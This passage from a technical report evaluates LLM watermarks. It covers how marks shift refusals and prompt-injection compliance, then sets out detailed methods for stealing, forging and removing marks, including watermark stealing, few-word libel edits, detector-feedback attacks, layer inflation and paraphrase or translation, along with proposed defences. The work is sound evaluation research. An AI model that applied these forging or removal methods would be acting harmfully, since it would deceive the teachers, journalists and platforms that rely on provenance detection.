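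A watermark can also make text less fluent, so worse writing might account for the changed behaviour. To test this, Verma and colleagues generated several marked answers to each prompt and kept the one with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. They then scored the chosen answers with a reward model trained on human preferences to grade helpfulness and safety. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, picking the most fluent answer recovered none of the lost score with the red-green list and a little with Gumbel-max sampling, where adding more candidates didn't help. Fluent marked answers were evidently no safer than the rest. The test is indirect, though, because it doesn't compare marked and unmarked answers of equal fluency.

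The reward score dropped appreciably only at temperatures above about 0.6. Most of these tests used a temperature of 1.0, and the effect should be smaller at about 0.7, which developers often use.

### Choosing among several marked answers

Verma and colleagues propose a remedy called alignment resampling. The model writes two to four watermarked answers, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. The provider doesn't have to retrain the model or change the prompt.

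If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of n answers should beat the average marked answer by at least

σ × sqrt(ln n / (π ln 2))

which is 0.56σ for two answers and 0.80σ for four. If the watermark lowers the average score by less than 0.56σ, two answers are enough to make up for it. In the experiments, two to four answers brought truthfulness and safety back to the level of the unmarked model or above it. A second reward model gave similar results.

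The above-baseline result comes from comparing the best of several marked answers with a single unmarked one. Choosing the best of several answers, say four per request, would have made the unmarked model safer too. So the remedy can compensate for the watermark's effect, but this comparison doesn't show that the effect has gone.

The extra answers barely affected detection. Across three models and both watermarks, they changed the share of marked texts that the detectors missed by at most 1.5 percentage points. The detectors wrongly flagged between 4% and 10% of unmarked texts, a much looser standard than the 1% common elsewhere.

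Gumbel-max sampling needs an extra change because, with a fixed key, it gives the same answer every time, so there are no alternatives to choose from. Verma and colleagues keep the keyed scores but use them as weights in a fresh random draw, instead of always taking the highest-scoring token. They acknowledge that the scheme is then no longer distortion-free. For example, when there are two possible tokens and one has a probability of 90%, its probability falls to 81.6% on average.

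The distortion can multiply the probability of a rare token, even though they describe it as bounded because no probability in the two-token case moves by more than about 8 percentage points. By the same formula, a token with a probability of 0.1% rises to about 0.6%. If that token begins a harmful tool call, the modified sampler makes it about six times as likely, and the reward model has to catch the additional calls.

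They also did not try the remedy on SynthID-Text, where it may work less well under an unfavourable key. If each answer has a 30% chance of opening with "Sure", all four will do so less than 1% of the time, so the reward model can nearly always choose a refusal. If the key has raised the chance to 95%, all four will open with "Sure" 81% of the time. The provider could generate each answer under a different key, but the detector would then have to try all of those keys, which would add false alarms.

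With an agent, the reward model must choose between drafts before any tool runs, because choosing a different draft later can't undo an action such as sending an email. It must also judge the answer by what the user wanted, even though the text it reads may include the injected instruction.

### From open models to deployed ones

Anthropic says its internal testing found no effect of the watermark on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text. This is consistent with Lasso's results, because a test of content and readability can find no difference on average even when individual refusals and tool calls change in both directions.

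Anthropic also cites Google's comparison of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which was far too coarse to detect an effect on injections. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains an injection, and the watermark raises compliance in those conversations by 12.5 percentage points. It would then change the outcome of about one conversation in 80,000, or 0.00125%. The thumbs-up rates in Google's test differed by 0.01%, eight times as much, and that difference was well within what chance could produce. Users may well also give a thumbs-up to an answer without noticing that the assistant followed instructions injected through a web page.

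The open-model results don't transfer directly to Claude or Gemini. A model that reliably resists injections has few borderline cases in which the watermark key could change the outcome. In Anthropic's test on the Gray Swan benchmark, 0.07% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. At that rate, two independent runs would disagree on at most 0.14% of attempts, compared with the 23.5% reported for Gemma. The effect could still matter in scenarios where the model refuses much less consistently, and Anthropic's coding tests suggest that success rates vary widely between scenarios.

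The key is harder to account for. Testing one key on an open model can show that a watermark is able to shift refusals, but not which way the provider's key shifts them. Testing more keys helps estimate how common it is for a key to raise compliance. If an evaluator tries 20 random keys and none raises compliance by more than 5 points, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 14% of keys would do so on that model. But all users of a deployed model may share a single key, so one that raises compliance would affect all of them until the provider changed it.

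The provider can measure the effect by running the paired experiment on its own model, with the key it uses and its normal safeguards on. It could do this before adopting a key and reject any key that noticeably weakened refusals.

Outsiders have fewer options. Claude's users can't turn the mark off, so they can't run a paired test on its newest models. But OpenAI planned to let developers switch textGrain on for selected models. Anyone with a developer account could then send the same injections with the mark on and off, under OpenAI's real key. They would need to repeat the runs in both settings to measure ordinary variation.

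## Testing whether outsiders can learn the pattern and forge or remove the mark

An outsider who can switch a watermark on and off can compare the model's answers with and without it to find out which words the key makes more likely. This attack, called watermark stealing, doesn't reveal the key, but even a rough list of those words can be enough to forge or remove a mark. The attacker doesn't need to be able to switch the watermark off, because unmarked text from a different model works about as well for the comparison.

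### Words that appear too often

Suppose "grey" follows "cold and" 10% of the time in unmarked text and 18% of the time in a model's marked answers. The watermark key may be making "grey" more likely in that context. If "cold and" appeared only ten times, the difference would be about one extra "grey", which could easily be chance, but chance would be an unlikely explanation if it appeared 300 times.

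In 2024 a team at ETH Zurich turned this comparison into an automated attack, which *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* describes. For each token and context, the attacker computes

r = (token's share after this context in marked text) / (its share in unmarked text)

A token with r below 1 gets a score of 0. Any other token gets r/2, up to a maximum of 1, so "grey" in the example scores 0.9. To forge the mark, the attacker runs an open model and raises the logit of each token in proportion to its score. To remove the mark, they lower the logits in the same way while a paraphrasing model rewrites the text.

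The main target was SelfHash, a red-green variant whose green list depends on the three preceding tokens and the candidate token. SelfHash takes its seed from whichever of those tokens has the smallest hash value, so the attacker can often count what follows a single token instead of a three-token context. This helps because three-token contexts rarely repeat, which should make their counts too small to use. Without this shortcut, the share of successful forgeries fell from about 80% to below 50%.

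The attacker sent 30,000 requests, which would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices in January 2024, and never used a detector. After that, they could forge as many texts as they liked without sending more requests. With the detector set to a false positive rate of 0.1%, more than 80% of the forgeries passed as watermarked and got at least 6.5 out of 10 for quality from GPT-4. About 10,000 requests worked nearly as well. The attack also put the mark on answers to harmful questions, although the attacker had learned the pattern only from harmless text. The attacker's own model, which rarely refused, wrote the harmful content.

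Stealing also helped attackers remove the mark. On SelfHash answers of about 1,000 tokens, the paraphrasing model DIPPER almost never removed the mark by itself, but it succeeded more than 80% of the time when it used the stolen scores.

ETH's texts were strongly marked, with a bias of δ = 4 and a green share of 25%, which makes a typical green token about 3.8 times as frequent as in unmarked text. With δ = 2 and a share of 50%, it is about 1.8 times as frequent, and an attacker needs many more examples to notice the increase. Differences in settings like these may partly explain why MarkSec's detectors accepted at most 1% of the same attack's forgeries.

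Using several keys leaves an attacker fewer examples of each key to learn from, but it did little to prevent forgery. When the model picked one of four keys at random for each answer, 68% to 73% of forgeries still succeeded. Switching between two keys at every token is worse for the provider, because the detector must accept a token that is green under either key. If each key makes 25% of tokens green, 44% of the tokens in unmarked text would then count as green.

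Using many keys would make the pattern harder to steal but the mark easier to remove. Pang, Hu and colleagues point out in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (2024) that different keys push the model's choices in different directions, so an attacker who requests the same continuation many times can average out the keys' effects and recover the model's unmarked preferences. In one example, a passage about Alan Turing written this way scored z = 2.40, compared with 5.98 for an ordinary marked passage.

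### Adaptive Stealing

ETH's attack combines its counts in a fixed way, based on a guess about which of the preceding tokens matter. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Adaptive Stealing, which doesn't rely on a single guess. It builds eight tables of scores, one for each combination of the last three token positions that the watermark might use. An attacker who has never seen "two of the" in marked text has probably seen "the" thousands of times, so the table that uses only the last token still provides some guidance.

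At each step, the attacker's model lists its 128 most likely next tokens. The method then picks the table that gives the most weight to the listed tokens that often followed the same context in the marked sample. The method needs no detector and no token probabilities from the provider.

Zhang and colleagues gave both attacks 10,000 marked texts of 400 tokens and tested the attacks on 200-token outputs at a 1% false positive rate. The ranges in the table cover two watermarked models and two sets of prompts.

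| Share of texts the detector flagged | Red-green list | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|
| Forged with ETH's attack | 6–19% | 2–4% |
| Forged with Adaptive Stealing | 36–48% | 4–13% |
| Marked, then paraphrased by DIPPER | 5–27% | 7–19% |
| Marked, then paraphrased with Adaptive Stealing | 2–3% | 1–4% |

Adaptive Stealing clearly improved on the older attack, and with 2,000 texts it forged the red-green mark about as well as the older one did with 10,000. But the forgery rates count texts regardless of quality, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method damages the writing relatively heavily. Removal was close to perfect, though for texts this short, paraphrasing alone accounted for most of it.

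Forgery success also depends on the attacker's model. The table's figures are for an attacker using Qwen2.5-7B. When the attacker's model came from the same family as the watermarked one, and so split text into the same tokens, 90% to 98% of the red-green forgeries passed. An evaluator who tests only one attacking model could therefore badly underestimate the risk.

Knowing the watermark's design also helps an attacker. Zhang and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the chance that a forged text scores higher than an unmarked one, where 0.5 means the forgery carries no mark. When the green list depended only on the token three places back, Adaptive Stealing reached 0.89, but the one table that used exactly that position reached 0.99. When the list depended on the token four places back, which the attack didn't cover, its AUC fell to 0.61. The attacker could cover earlier positions, but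 each added position doubles the number of tables.

### ETH's tests of SynthID-Text

The ETH group applied its methods to a replica of SynthID-Text soon after Google released the code. Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024), in *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, tested whether an outsider could detect that a model used the watermark, forge it and remove it.

Outsiders could detect the watermark without the key by sending thousands of similar prompts and looking for a shift in the model's word choices that stays the same whenever the preceding tokens do. A version of this test designed for red-green lists also worked on SynthID-Text. On Gemma-7B, *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) reports a median p-value of 0.000 over 100 runs. The tester has to estimate the length of the seeding context correctly, because an overestimate triggers repeated context masking,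 which turns the watermark off.

The group found no reliable sign of the watermark on the Gemini 1.5 developer interface. This is consistent with Google's statement that only the Gemini app and website used it. Because providers now announce their watermarks, the test may be more useful to evaluators checking those announcements than to someone looking for a secret watermark.

Jovanović and colleagues found SynthID-Text much harder to forge than earlier schemes. They started with a red-green list, added SynthID-Text's components one at a time, and attacked each version. They counted a forgery only if it was well written and the detector identified it as watermarked at a 0.1% false positive rate.

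| Watermark or change in the test | Successful forgeries |
|---|---|
| Red-green list with a three-token context | 82% |
| Longer context | 15% |
| Tournament added | 9% |
| Repeated context masking added, which completes SynthID-Text | 4% |
| 90,000 requests instead of 30,000 | 15% |
| Bayesian detector instead of a weighted mean | 5% |

The longer context made the largest difference. The attacker's 30,000 answers contained at most 24 million tokens. The watermarked model, Llama 2, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each appeared at most about 750 times on average, often enough for the attacker to count which tokens followed it. But there are about 10^18 possible sequences of four tokens, and almost none of them appeared. Those that recurred were mostly stock phrases, and the word after a stock phrase is often too predictable to carry much of the mark.

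The tournament probably helps resist the attack because it favours tokens unevenly. The attack is based on the assumption that the watermark adds the same bias to every green token, as a red-green list does. In a tournament, the boost depends on a token's scores over 30 rounds and on the scores of the tokens it competes against. Masking weakens the remaining signal by leaving repeats of a phrase unmarked, and the attacker needs those repeats.

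The Bayesian detector resists forgery for a different reason. It is trained on marked answers from one model and unmarked text by people, so it partly recognises that model's style, and a forger writes with a different model. However, *TextSeal* (2026) points out that a Bayesian score has no principled threshold that guarantees, say, at most one false accusation in 10,000 documents.

The 15% result means that these protections make forgery harder but not impossible. The group hadn't adapted its attack to SynthID-Text, and left open whether ten times as many requests would do better. At the 2024 price, 900,000 requests would have cost about $1,260. Adaptive Stealing's success rates of 4% to 13% came from a smaller sample and a looser threshold, so they aren't conclusive. Even a 4% success rate could be useful to someone who floods a website with 1,000 attempted forgeries, since about 40 would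 carry the mark. Separate tests may detect such forgeries from the statistical traces they leave.

The paraphraser DIPPER, used without any stolen information about the watermark, removed SynthID-Text's mark from answers of about 1,000 tokens more than 90% of the time while keeping the meaning, compared with 2% and 26% for two red-green schemes. Adding stolen information raised the removal rate for SynthID-Text to nearly 100%. The four-token context that protects SynthID-Text against forgery is also its main weakness against removal.

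A forger could also train a model on marked answers until it reproduces the mark by itself. *DITTO* (2025) develops this approach into an attack. Liu, Cong and colleagues found that such a copy usually kept a red-green mark, but ETH didn't try this on SynthID-Text. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) gives some idea of what might happen by measuring how much of the mark a trained copy inherits. One of its results for SynthID-Text's pairwise setting is a p-value of about 10^-63 over 20,000 tokens, equivalent to a z of 16.8.

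If the evidence grows with the square root of length, as it usually does, a 400-token passage would have an average z-score of about 2.4. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would accept around half of such passages as watermarked, and one with a 0.1% rate would accept a quarter. This rough extrapolation suggests that training a copy could be a more serious threat to SynthID-Text than counting words.

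### Forgery with a few changed words

All of these forgeries need thousands of watermarked answers. Someone who wants only one damaging passage can instead ask the model for a harmless passage and edit it. Milis and colleagues describe this piggyback attack.

The earlier passage, with 140 green tokens out of 200, scores z = 5.66. Replacing three tokens in a scheme with a one-token context affects six positions, the three new tokens and the token after each. Each of these positions now has a 50% chance of being green instead of 70%, so the passage loses 1.2 green tokens on average and z falls to 5.49. With a four-token context, the edits affect up to 15 positions and z falls to 5.23, still well above the threshold of 4.

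Pang and colleagues tested this on 500 prompts with Llama-2-7B and a red-green list. They told GPT-4 to change fewer than three words in each marked passage so that it became inaccurate or meant the opposite. About 94% of the edited passages still scored above 4. The researchers read 100 of them and judged 92 fluent and wrong. In one, the edit made Alan Turing an American scientist born in 1950, and the score stayed at 5.98.

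Larger changes also went undetected. An attacker could add more than 40 toxic words at random positions in a typical 200-token passage before it lost the mark. Pang and colleagues found similar results for Unigram and for a sampling-based watermark, but didn't test SynthID-Text.

The detector can't distinguish an honest correction from a libel, so Pang and colleagues conclude that a robust watermark isn't suitable as the only proof that a text is authentic. They suggest adding a digital signature, which a forger can't produce without the provider's private key. A valid signature would show that a passage is exactly what the model wrote, but the lack of a valid one would mean little, since any edit, even fixing a typo, would invalidate it. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) pursues a related idea, combining watermarks to reveal both a text's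 origin and later changes.

### What a public detector gives away

A detector that anyone can use would help teachers, journalists and people wrongly accused of using AI. It would also help attackers, who could use it to check whether they had forged or removed the mark.

Even a yes-or-no answer from a detector can make a weak forgery method reliable. If 4% of forged texts pass, the forger needs about 25 attempts on average to find one, and 100 attempts would almost certainly be enough. In ETH's tests on SelfHash, using a detector to pick the best of five forgeries raised the success rate from about 80% to nearly 100%.

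Detector scores help attackers much more. Pang and colleagues assume a detector that returns a z-score or p-value and an attacker who builds a text one token at a time. At each step, the attacker submits possible continuations and keeps one that lowers the score, to remove the mark, or raises it, to forge one. A forger can take the candidates from their own small model. For removal, the attacker takes them from the watermarked model, which must reveal its five most likely tokens and their probabilities at each position. The number of queries grows in proportion to the length of the text. In the Turing example, the removal attack lowered the z-score to 1.47 with hardly any loss of fluency.

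Production services already withhold some detector information. According to *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025), Gemini returned only a binary result, with no confidence value. Google's open detector can also return "uncertain", which gives an attacker a little more information because it shows when an edit has moved the text closer to the threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI currently limit their detectors to approved users, so an attacker would need such a user's access.

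For a public detector, Pang and colleagues propose adding random noise to the score, a technique from differential privacy, which protects individual records in published statistics. In a 200-token text, one more or one fewer green token changes z by about 0.14. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 would hide that change from someone who queried the detector once. But an attacker could submit the same text several hundred times and average out the noise. The proposed detector therefore computes the noise from the text, so the same text always gets the same answer.

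Pang and colleagues report that this effectively counters forgery. An attacker can still get useful feedback by changing an unimportant word elsewhere to get fresh noise, then averaging over many versions. That would take far more queries, and a provider could notice hundreds of nearly identical texts. Some privacy protections would make them harder to notice. *VOW* (2026) proposes "oblivious" detection, a cryptographic term for a check in which the server doesn't learn the input. This would protect a teacher who submits a student's essay, but it could also hide an attacker's near-identical queries.

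Noise also makes detection harder for honest users. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the detection threshold would have to rise from 4 to about 5.66 to keep the same false positive rate. A text with 70% green tokens would then need 200 tokens instead of 100 to reach the threshold on average.

### The layer inflation attack

A different kind of attack on SynthID-Text appeared in 2026. It tries to hide the watermark by adding more rounds to the tournament that selects each token. Later rounds already add less evidence than early ones, and once a single token has all the probability, any further round adds only random values to the detection score.

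Omidi, Dong and Wang (2026) prove in *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System* that a detector using the plain mean score gets better and then worse as the number of watermarking layers grows. On Gemma-7B, with texts of 100 tokens and a 1% false positive rate, the detector found 4% of marked texts with one layer, 88% with 28 layers and 1% with 100 layers.

Omidi and colleagues' layer inflation attack tries to add tournament layers from outside. To choose each token of the answer, the attacker sends the same prompt 32 times and runs their own five-round tournament among the 32 candidates returned. Omidi and colleagues tested this on 1,000 prompts whose answers the detector had previously flagged. After the attack, the detector flagged none of Gemma-7B's answers, 1% of Mistral-7B's and 5% of those from a GPT-2 model.

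The theorem doesn't explain such a large effect. The provider's detector scores only the provider's own 30 layers, not the attacker's five. A tournament between pairs is also non-distorting, so each candidate wins in proportion to its share of the 32 draws, averaged over the attacker's random scores. The winner should match the provider's key about as well as a single ordinary draw would. Even if the detector did include five layers of random scores averaging 0.5, the average score would fall only from 0.548 to about 0.541, still above the threshold of 0.515. Adding neutral layers can't produce the 0.486 that Omidi and colleagues report, because it is lower than the 0.5 expected of unmarked text.

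The mark may instead have disappeared because the attack requests one token at a time. If the software starts each request with an empty context, or a chat template inserts markers before the reply, the sampler's seeds won't match the ones the detector rebuilds. If the context list lasted across requests, most of the 32 draws would also be unmarked. In any of these cases, the attacker wouldn't need the tournament to remove the mark. An evaluator could test this by repeating the attack with one candidate per token instead of 32.

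*Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, a shorter account of the same work, calls the attack "black-box" because it needs neither the key nor the model's weights. But the attacker must be able to supply the exact beginning of an answer, have the model continue from there and stop it after one token. An ordinary chat window allows none of this, though a developer interface might. A 100-token passage takes 3,200 requests, and a model that always reasons before answering would do so for each one.

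Omidi and colleagues tested the attack only against the mean score, but their analysis favours the Bayesian score, which doesn't get worse as layers are added. The attack takes 3,200 requests for one paragraph, and anyone who can make that many could instead ask another model to reword the paragraph once.

### What a production service would permit

A provider can't easily prevent stealing by restricting access, because the attacker uses ordinary answers to ordinary prompts. At $15 per million output tokens, 30,000 answers of 800 tokens would cost $360, and the attacker could spread the requests over many accounts. Monitoring may or may not detect the attacker from their pattern of use. The other attacks have widely varying requirements.

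| Attack | Requests | Access needed | Would a production service permit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting that a mark is present | Thousands of similar prompts | Answers only | Probably through a developer interface; ETH judged the Gemini app and website unsuitable |
| Watermark stealing | 10,000 to 90,000 | Answers only | Yes, within the account's usage limits |
| Adaptive Stealing | 2,000 to 10,000 | Answers only | Yes, within the account's usage limits |
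| Averaging over many keys | Grows with the length of the text | Repeated continuations under different keys | Only if the provider switches between many keys |
| Changing a few words | One | One marked answer | Yes, and the editing happens outside the service |
| Following a detector's scores | Grows with the length of the text | Scores, plus the top five token probabilities for removal | Not where the detector gives only a verdict or accepts only approved users |
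| Layer inflation | 32 per token | Control over where each answer starts and stops | Not in a chat window; possibly through a developer interface |

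## Testing what rewriting does to the mark

Rewording needs only the finished passage, and the provider can't see it happen. Other removal attacks are therefore worthwhile only if they do something rewording can't, such as keeping the original wording. To judge them, an evaluator first needs to know how much of the mark ordinary rewording destroys.

### How edits wear down the score

The earlier passage of 200 tokens, 140 of them green, scores z = 5.66. Suppose someone replaces 30% of its tokens, scattered at random, without knowing the key. In a red-green scheme with a one-token context, the detector scores each token together with the one before it. A pair keeps its evidence only if both tokens survive, which happens 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. Surviving pairs are still green 70% of the time, and disturbed pairs 50% of the time, like unmarked text. The expected green share is

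0.49 × 0.70 + 0.51 × 0.50 = 59.8%

or 119.6 tokens, and z falls to 19.6 / 7.07 = 2.8.

With a four-token context, five tokens in a row must survive, which happens 17% of the time. The green share falls to 53.4% and z falls to about 1, a score that unmarked text reaches about one time in six. In general, replacing a share r of the tokens multiplies z by (1 − r)^(h + 1), where h is the context length.

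| Share of tokens replaced | No context (Unigram) | One-token context | Four-token context |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.66 | 5.66 | 5.66 |
| 10% | 5.09 | 4.58 | 3.34 |
| 30% | 3.96 | 2.77 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 2.83 | 1.41 | 0.18 |

Longer passages can make up for the loss, but only to a point. A passage that needed 100 tokens to reach z = 4 before editing needs about 420 after 30% replacement with a one-token context, and about 3,500 with a four-token context. SynthID-Text's detector averages scores instead of counting green tokens, but the same factor applies to the amount by which its average exceeds 0.5.

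The calculation assumes scattered edits. If someone rewrites a single block of 60 tokens in a 200-token text, a watermark with a four-token context is lost only in that block and the four tokens after it, and z stays at about 3.85. Scattered edits therefore weaken the watermark far more than rewriting one block, even when both change 30% of the text.

Padding marked text with human-written text lowers the detection score without changing any marked words. Two hundred marked tokens inside 2,000 human-written ones give z = 1.7 for the whole document. *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on SynthID-Text and found that at this ratio the detector did little better than guessing. A detector can still find the mark by scoring the document in pieces. With eleven pieces of 200 tokens, an overall false positive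 rate of 1% requires a threshold of z = 3.12 for each piece, and a piece that contained the whole marked passage would score 5.66. The pieces should overlap, because a passage split evenly between two of them would score only 2.8 in each.

### Synonyms and typing errors

Han and colleagues also replaced words with synonyms, and their results seem to contradict the arithmetic. They tested 200 marked and 200 unmarked passages of 200 tokens from a small Llama model. After nominal replacement of 30%, 50% and 70% of the words, the detector still found 98%, 91% and 82% of the marked passages, with false positive rates between 0.5% and 3.5%. If 70% of the tokens had actually changed at random, a watermark with a four-token context would have kept 0.2% of its evidence, and the detector would have found almost none of the marked passages.

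The replacement method probably explains the difference. The software hid one word at a time and filled the gap with the word to which the language model BERT assigned the highest probability. That is often the original word, so many of the "replacements" may have changed nothing. An evaluator who repeats the test should count the words that differ from the original.

*Character-Level Perturbations Disrupt LLM Watermarks* found that character edits removed watermarks with fewer changes than word replacement or paraphrasing when the attacker had no detector to consult. It tested swapped letters, deleted letters, invisible characters and look-alike letters from other alphabets, across five watermarks and two models. The paper's explanation is that a misspelled word no longer matches an entry in the model's vocabulary, so the tokenizer breaks it into several pieces, each with a value unrelated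 to the original word's.

Splitting words into more tokens may account for only part of the advantage typing errors have over word substitutions. If 20 typing errors in the 200-token passage each turn one token into three, z falls to 3.05 with a four-token context, compared with 3.34 for replacing the same 20 tokens with other words. It may matter more that typing errors work in any word, including names and technical terms that have no synonym.

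A provider can reverse many of these edits before scoring the text by deleting invisible characters, converting look-alike letters and correcting the spelling. This restores most of the original tokens and, with them, the mark. *Character-Level Perturbations Disrupt LLM Watermarks* argues that an attacker can get around any fixed defence by choosing a different kind of edit, and reports that an attack combining several kinds of edit defeated the defences the paper tested. But an essay full of misspellings will get a lower grade, and Cyrillic letters in an English essay are good evidence that someone tampered with it.

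### Paraphrase and translation

*Vaporizer* (Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) ran nine attacks on text from 100 prompts and reported low success rates. Against SynthID-Text, the best attack removed the mark 14% of the time. However, the paper counted a removal only when the score fell below 0.5, about the average for unmarked text, so a detector with that threshold would wrongly flag about half of human-written text.

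The published averages and standard deviations allow a rough correction. Unmarked passages averaged 0.501 with a standard deviation of 0.009, so a 1% false positive rate puts the threshold near 0.522. The fourth column estimates how many passages would fall below that threshold, assuming normally distributed scores.

| Attack on SynthID-Text | Average score | Below 0.5, as reported | Below 0.522, estimated | Grammar errors per passage |
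|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | – | 1% | 2.3 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 0.510 | 11% | 90% | 24.4 |
| Swapping words | 0.512 | 9% | 85% | 9.9 |
| Deleting words | 0.514 | 3% | 80% | 5.5 |
| Translating into German and back | 0.526 | 2% | 40% | 2.2 |
| Paraphrasing with Pegasus | 0.538 | 14% | 35% | 0.1 |
| Paraphrasing with BART | 0.544 | 3% | 15% | 0.9 |

At the realistic threshold, Pegasus drops from first to fifth among the six attacks. Crude word edits remove most of the marks but leave text that few people would hand in. The fluent paraphrases from Pegasus and BART, two older language models, remove fewer than half.

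Ng and colleagues rank Unigram as the most robust of their three schemes, and it held up best against word edits. Synonym replacement lowered its average z only from 8.43 to 5.46, as one would expect, since Unigram doesn't depend on context. After paraphrasing with Pegasus, however, the highest score was 3.54, so a detector that required z > 4 would have missed all 100 passages. Ng and colleagues report a success rate of only 23% for Pegasus because they counted an attack as successful only when z fell below 0.

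Pegasus may have achieved this partly by shortening the text. After it paraphrased SynthID-Text's passages, about 60% of the average excess over 0.5 remained, and the scores varied four times as much as those of unmarked text. Short outputs would explain both this variation and the low z-scores on Unigram, since a z-score depends on length and an average doesn't. A paraphrase that drops half the content isn't a fair test of the mark, so an evaluator should report the text's length before and after paraphrasing.

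The third scheme hides a digital signature in the text, which anyone can check without a secret key. All nine attacks removed it every time.

Newer language models damage the mark more than these older tools do. In *Signature vs. Substance*, Guo, Smith and Uchendu (2025) marked text from OPT-1.3B with four schemes, then used 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 to paraphrase it or translate it into French and back. The table gives the AUC, which here is the chance that a marked text scores higher than an unmarked one. EWD is a red-green list scheme whose detector gives more weight to high-entropy tokens.

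| Watermark | No attack | Paraphrased | Translated and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-green list | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| EWD | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| UW | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| SIR | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

After translation, the red-green list scored 0.52, close to chance, whereas in *Vaporizer* translated passages kept much of their mark. The choice of translator probably matters. Ng and colleagues used small dedicated translation models, which tend to work phrase by phrase and may bring back many of the original words. Guo and colleagues used a general language model, which is freer to rephrase. Their quality measures compare marked with unmarked text, though, so they don't show how well the translations kept the meaning.

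Han and colleagues translated watermarked text into Chinese and back with two translators and found that the weaker one damaged the watermark more. They conclude that the quality of the translation matters more than the intermediate language. So both inaccurate and free translation can destroy a watermark, but only free translation leaves the attacker with useful text.

After translation through Chinese, the SynthID-Text detector found 67.5% of marked passages but also flagged 22.5% of unmarked ones. The researchers chose a new threshold after each attack to get the best F1 score, which combines the share of marked passages found with the share of flags that are correct. The F1 score here was 0.711, compared with 0.667 for a detector that flags every passage. A provider can't choose its threshold this way, because it doesn't know what has happened to the text.

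Tests with a fixed threshold provide better evidence about the watermarks now in use. In such tests by Li and colleagues and by the ETH group, paraphrasing removed SynthID-Text's mark about nine times in ten. Rijo's article reports OpenAI's own finding that detection fell to 17% once 25% of the words had changed.

### Marks that follow the meaning

If rewording changes the words but keeps the meaning, an obvious defense is to tie the mark to the meaning. Han and colleagues propose SynGuard, which combines SynthID-Text with SIR, the scheme that bases its preferences on the meaning of the preceding text. While the model writes, SynGuard adds both sets of preferences to the model's logits. The detector averages the two schemes' scores, with 70% of the weight on the meaning-based score.

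| Attack | SynthID-Text: marked found / unmarked flagged | SynGuard: marked found / unmarked flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms, nominally 70% of words | 82% / 3.5% | 96% / 3% |
| Mild paraphrase with DIPPER | 89.5% / 23% | 90% / 5% |
| Translation through Chinese and back | 67.5% / 22.5% | 68% / 7% |

Han and colleagues report an average F1 improvement of 11.1%. For paraphrase and translation, nearly all of the improvement comes from fewer false alarms. The paraphrases were also mild, with DIPPER's setting for vocabulary change at 10 out of 100.

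SynGuard takes about twice as long per passage as SynthID-Text (12.9 seconds against 6.1), which would be very expensive for a provider with hundreds of millions of users. There is also reason to doubt SIR, the half of the scheme that should make it robust. SIR did worst of the four schemes when Guo and colleagues paraphrased with Llama 3, and Li and colleagues found almost none of its marks on general instructions even before any attack.

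Ai and He (2026), in *PASA*, object to schemes like SynGuard that biasing the logits shifts the model's word frequencies. Their own scheme, PASA, is distortion-free. It first sorts the vocabulary into four clusters of tokens with similar meanings. For each new token:

1. The sampler adds up the model's probabilities within each cluster.
2. It caps each cluster's share at a limit and moves the excess into a fifth category, the overflow.
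3. It computes a seed from the key and the clusters (not the exact tokens) of the last few tokens, and uses the seed to draw one of the five categories.
4. If it draws a cluster, the model picks a token from that cluster. If it draws the overflow, the model picks from the clusters that exceeded the limit, in proportion to their excess.

Suppose the clusters have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and the limit is 25%. The sampler draws the clusters with probabilities of 25%, 25%, 15% and 5%, and the overflow with the remaining 30%. Of those 30 percentage points, 25 go to the first cluster and 5 to the second, which restores their original probabilities of 50% and 30%.

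The detector repeats the draw and counts how often the token in the text belongs to the cluster drawn. A synonym often falls in the same cluster as the word it replaces. When it does, the substitution preserves both the evidence at that position and the seeds for the tokens that follow.

Ai and He tested PASA on Llama-2-13B at a 1% false positive rate. After a language model replaced individual words, PASA's detector found 93% of marked passages, compared with 74% for a red-green list. Exp-edit, an older scheme designed to tolerate edits, did as well or better, but its text had about twice the perplexity of PASA's. PASA's advantage was clearer against strong paraphrasing with DIPPER, where its detector found between 54% and 59% of passages and the red-green list's found between 31% and 48%. The paper's text and table are inconsistent on whether heavier reordering of sentences lowers PASA's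 detection rate.

PASA adds only about 3% to generation time. Detection takes more computation because it requires running a second language model to estimate the cluster probabilities, and that model should use the same tokenizer as the original. The watermark is still difficult to detect in short texts.

PASA also directly tests the arithmetic on context length. With half of the words replaced, detection was 72% when the seed depended on three previous tokens and 15% when it depended on eight. But short contexts have a drawback that Ai and He mention only as a risk to the quality of the writing. Four clusters and three positions make 64 possible contexts, compared with about 10^18 for a four-token context in Llama 2's vocabulary. Each of the 64 would recur several times on every page, so outsiders could probably learn the pattern with little effort. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic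 Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, describes the same tension across the field, with meaning-level marks surviving paraphrase better and robust marks being easier to forge.

### Why no mark can survive every rewrite

*Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) argues that no watermark, on words or on meaning, can withstand a patient attacker. The argument has four premises:

1. The attacker can check quality. Given a prompt and an answer, some procedure tells them whether the answer is still as good as the one they started with.
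2. The attacker can make small random changes, such as rewriting one phrase, and a reasonable share of these changes keep the quality.
3. The changes connect the good answers. By making enough of them, the attacker can get from the marked answer to practically any other good answer, in a feasible number of steps.
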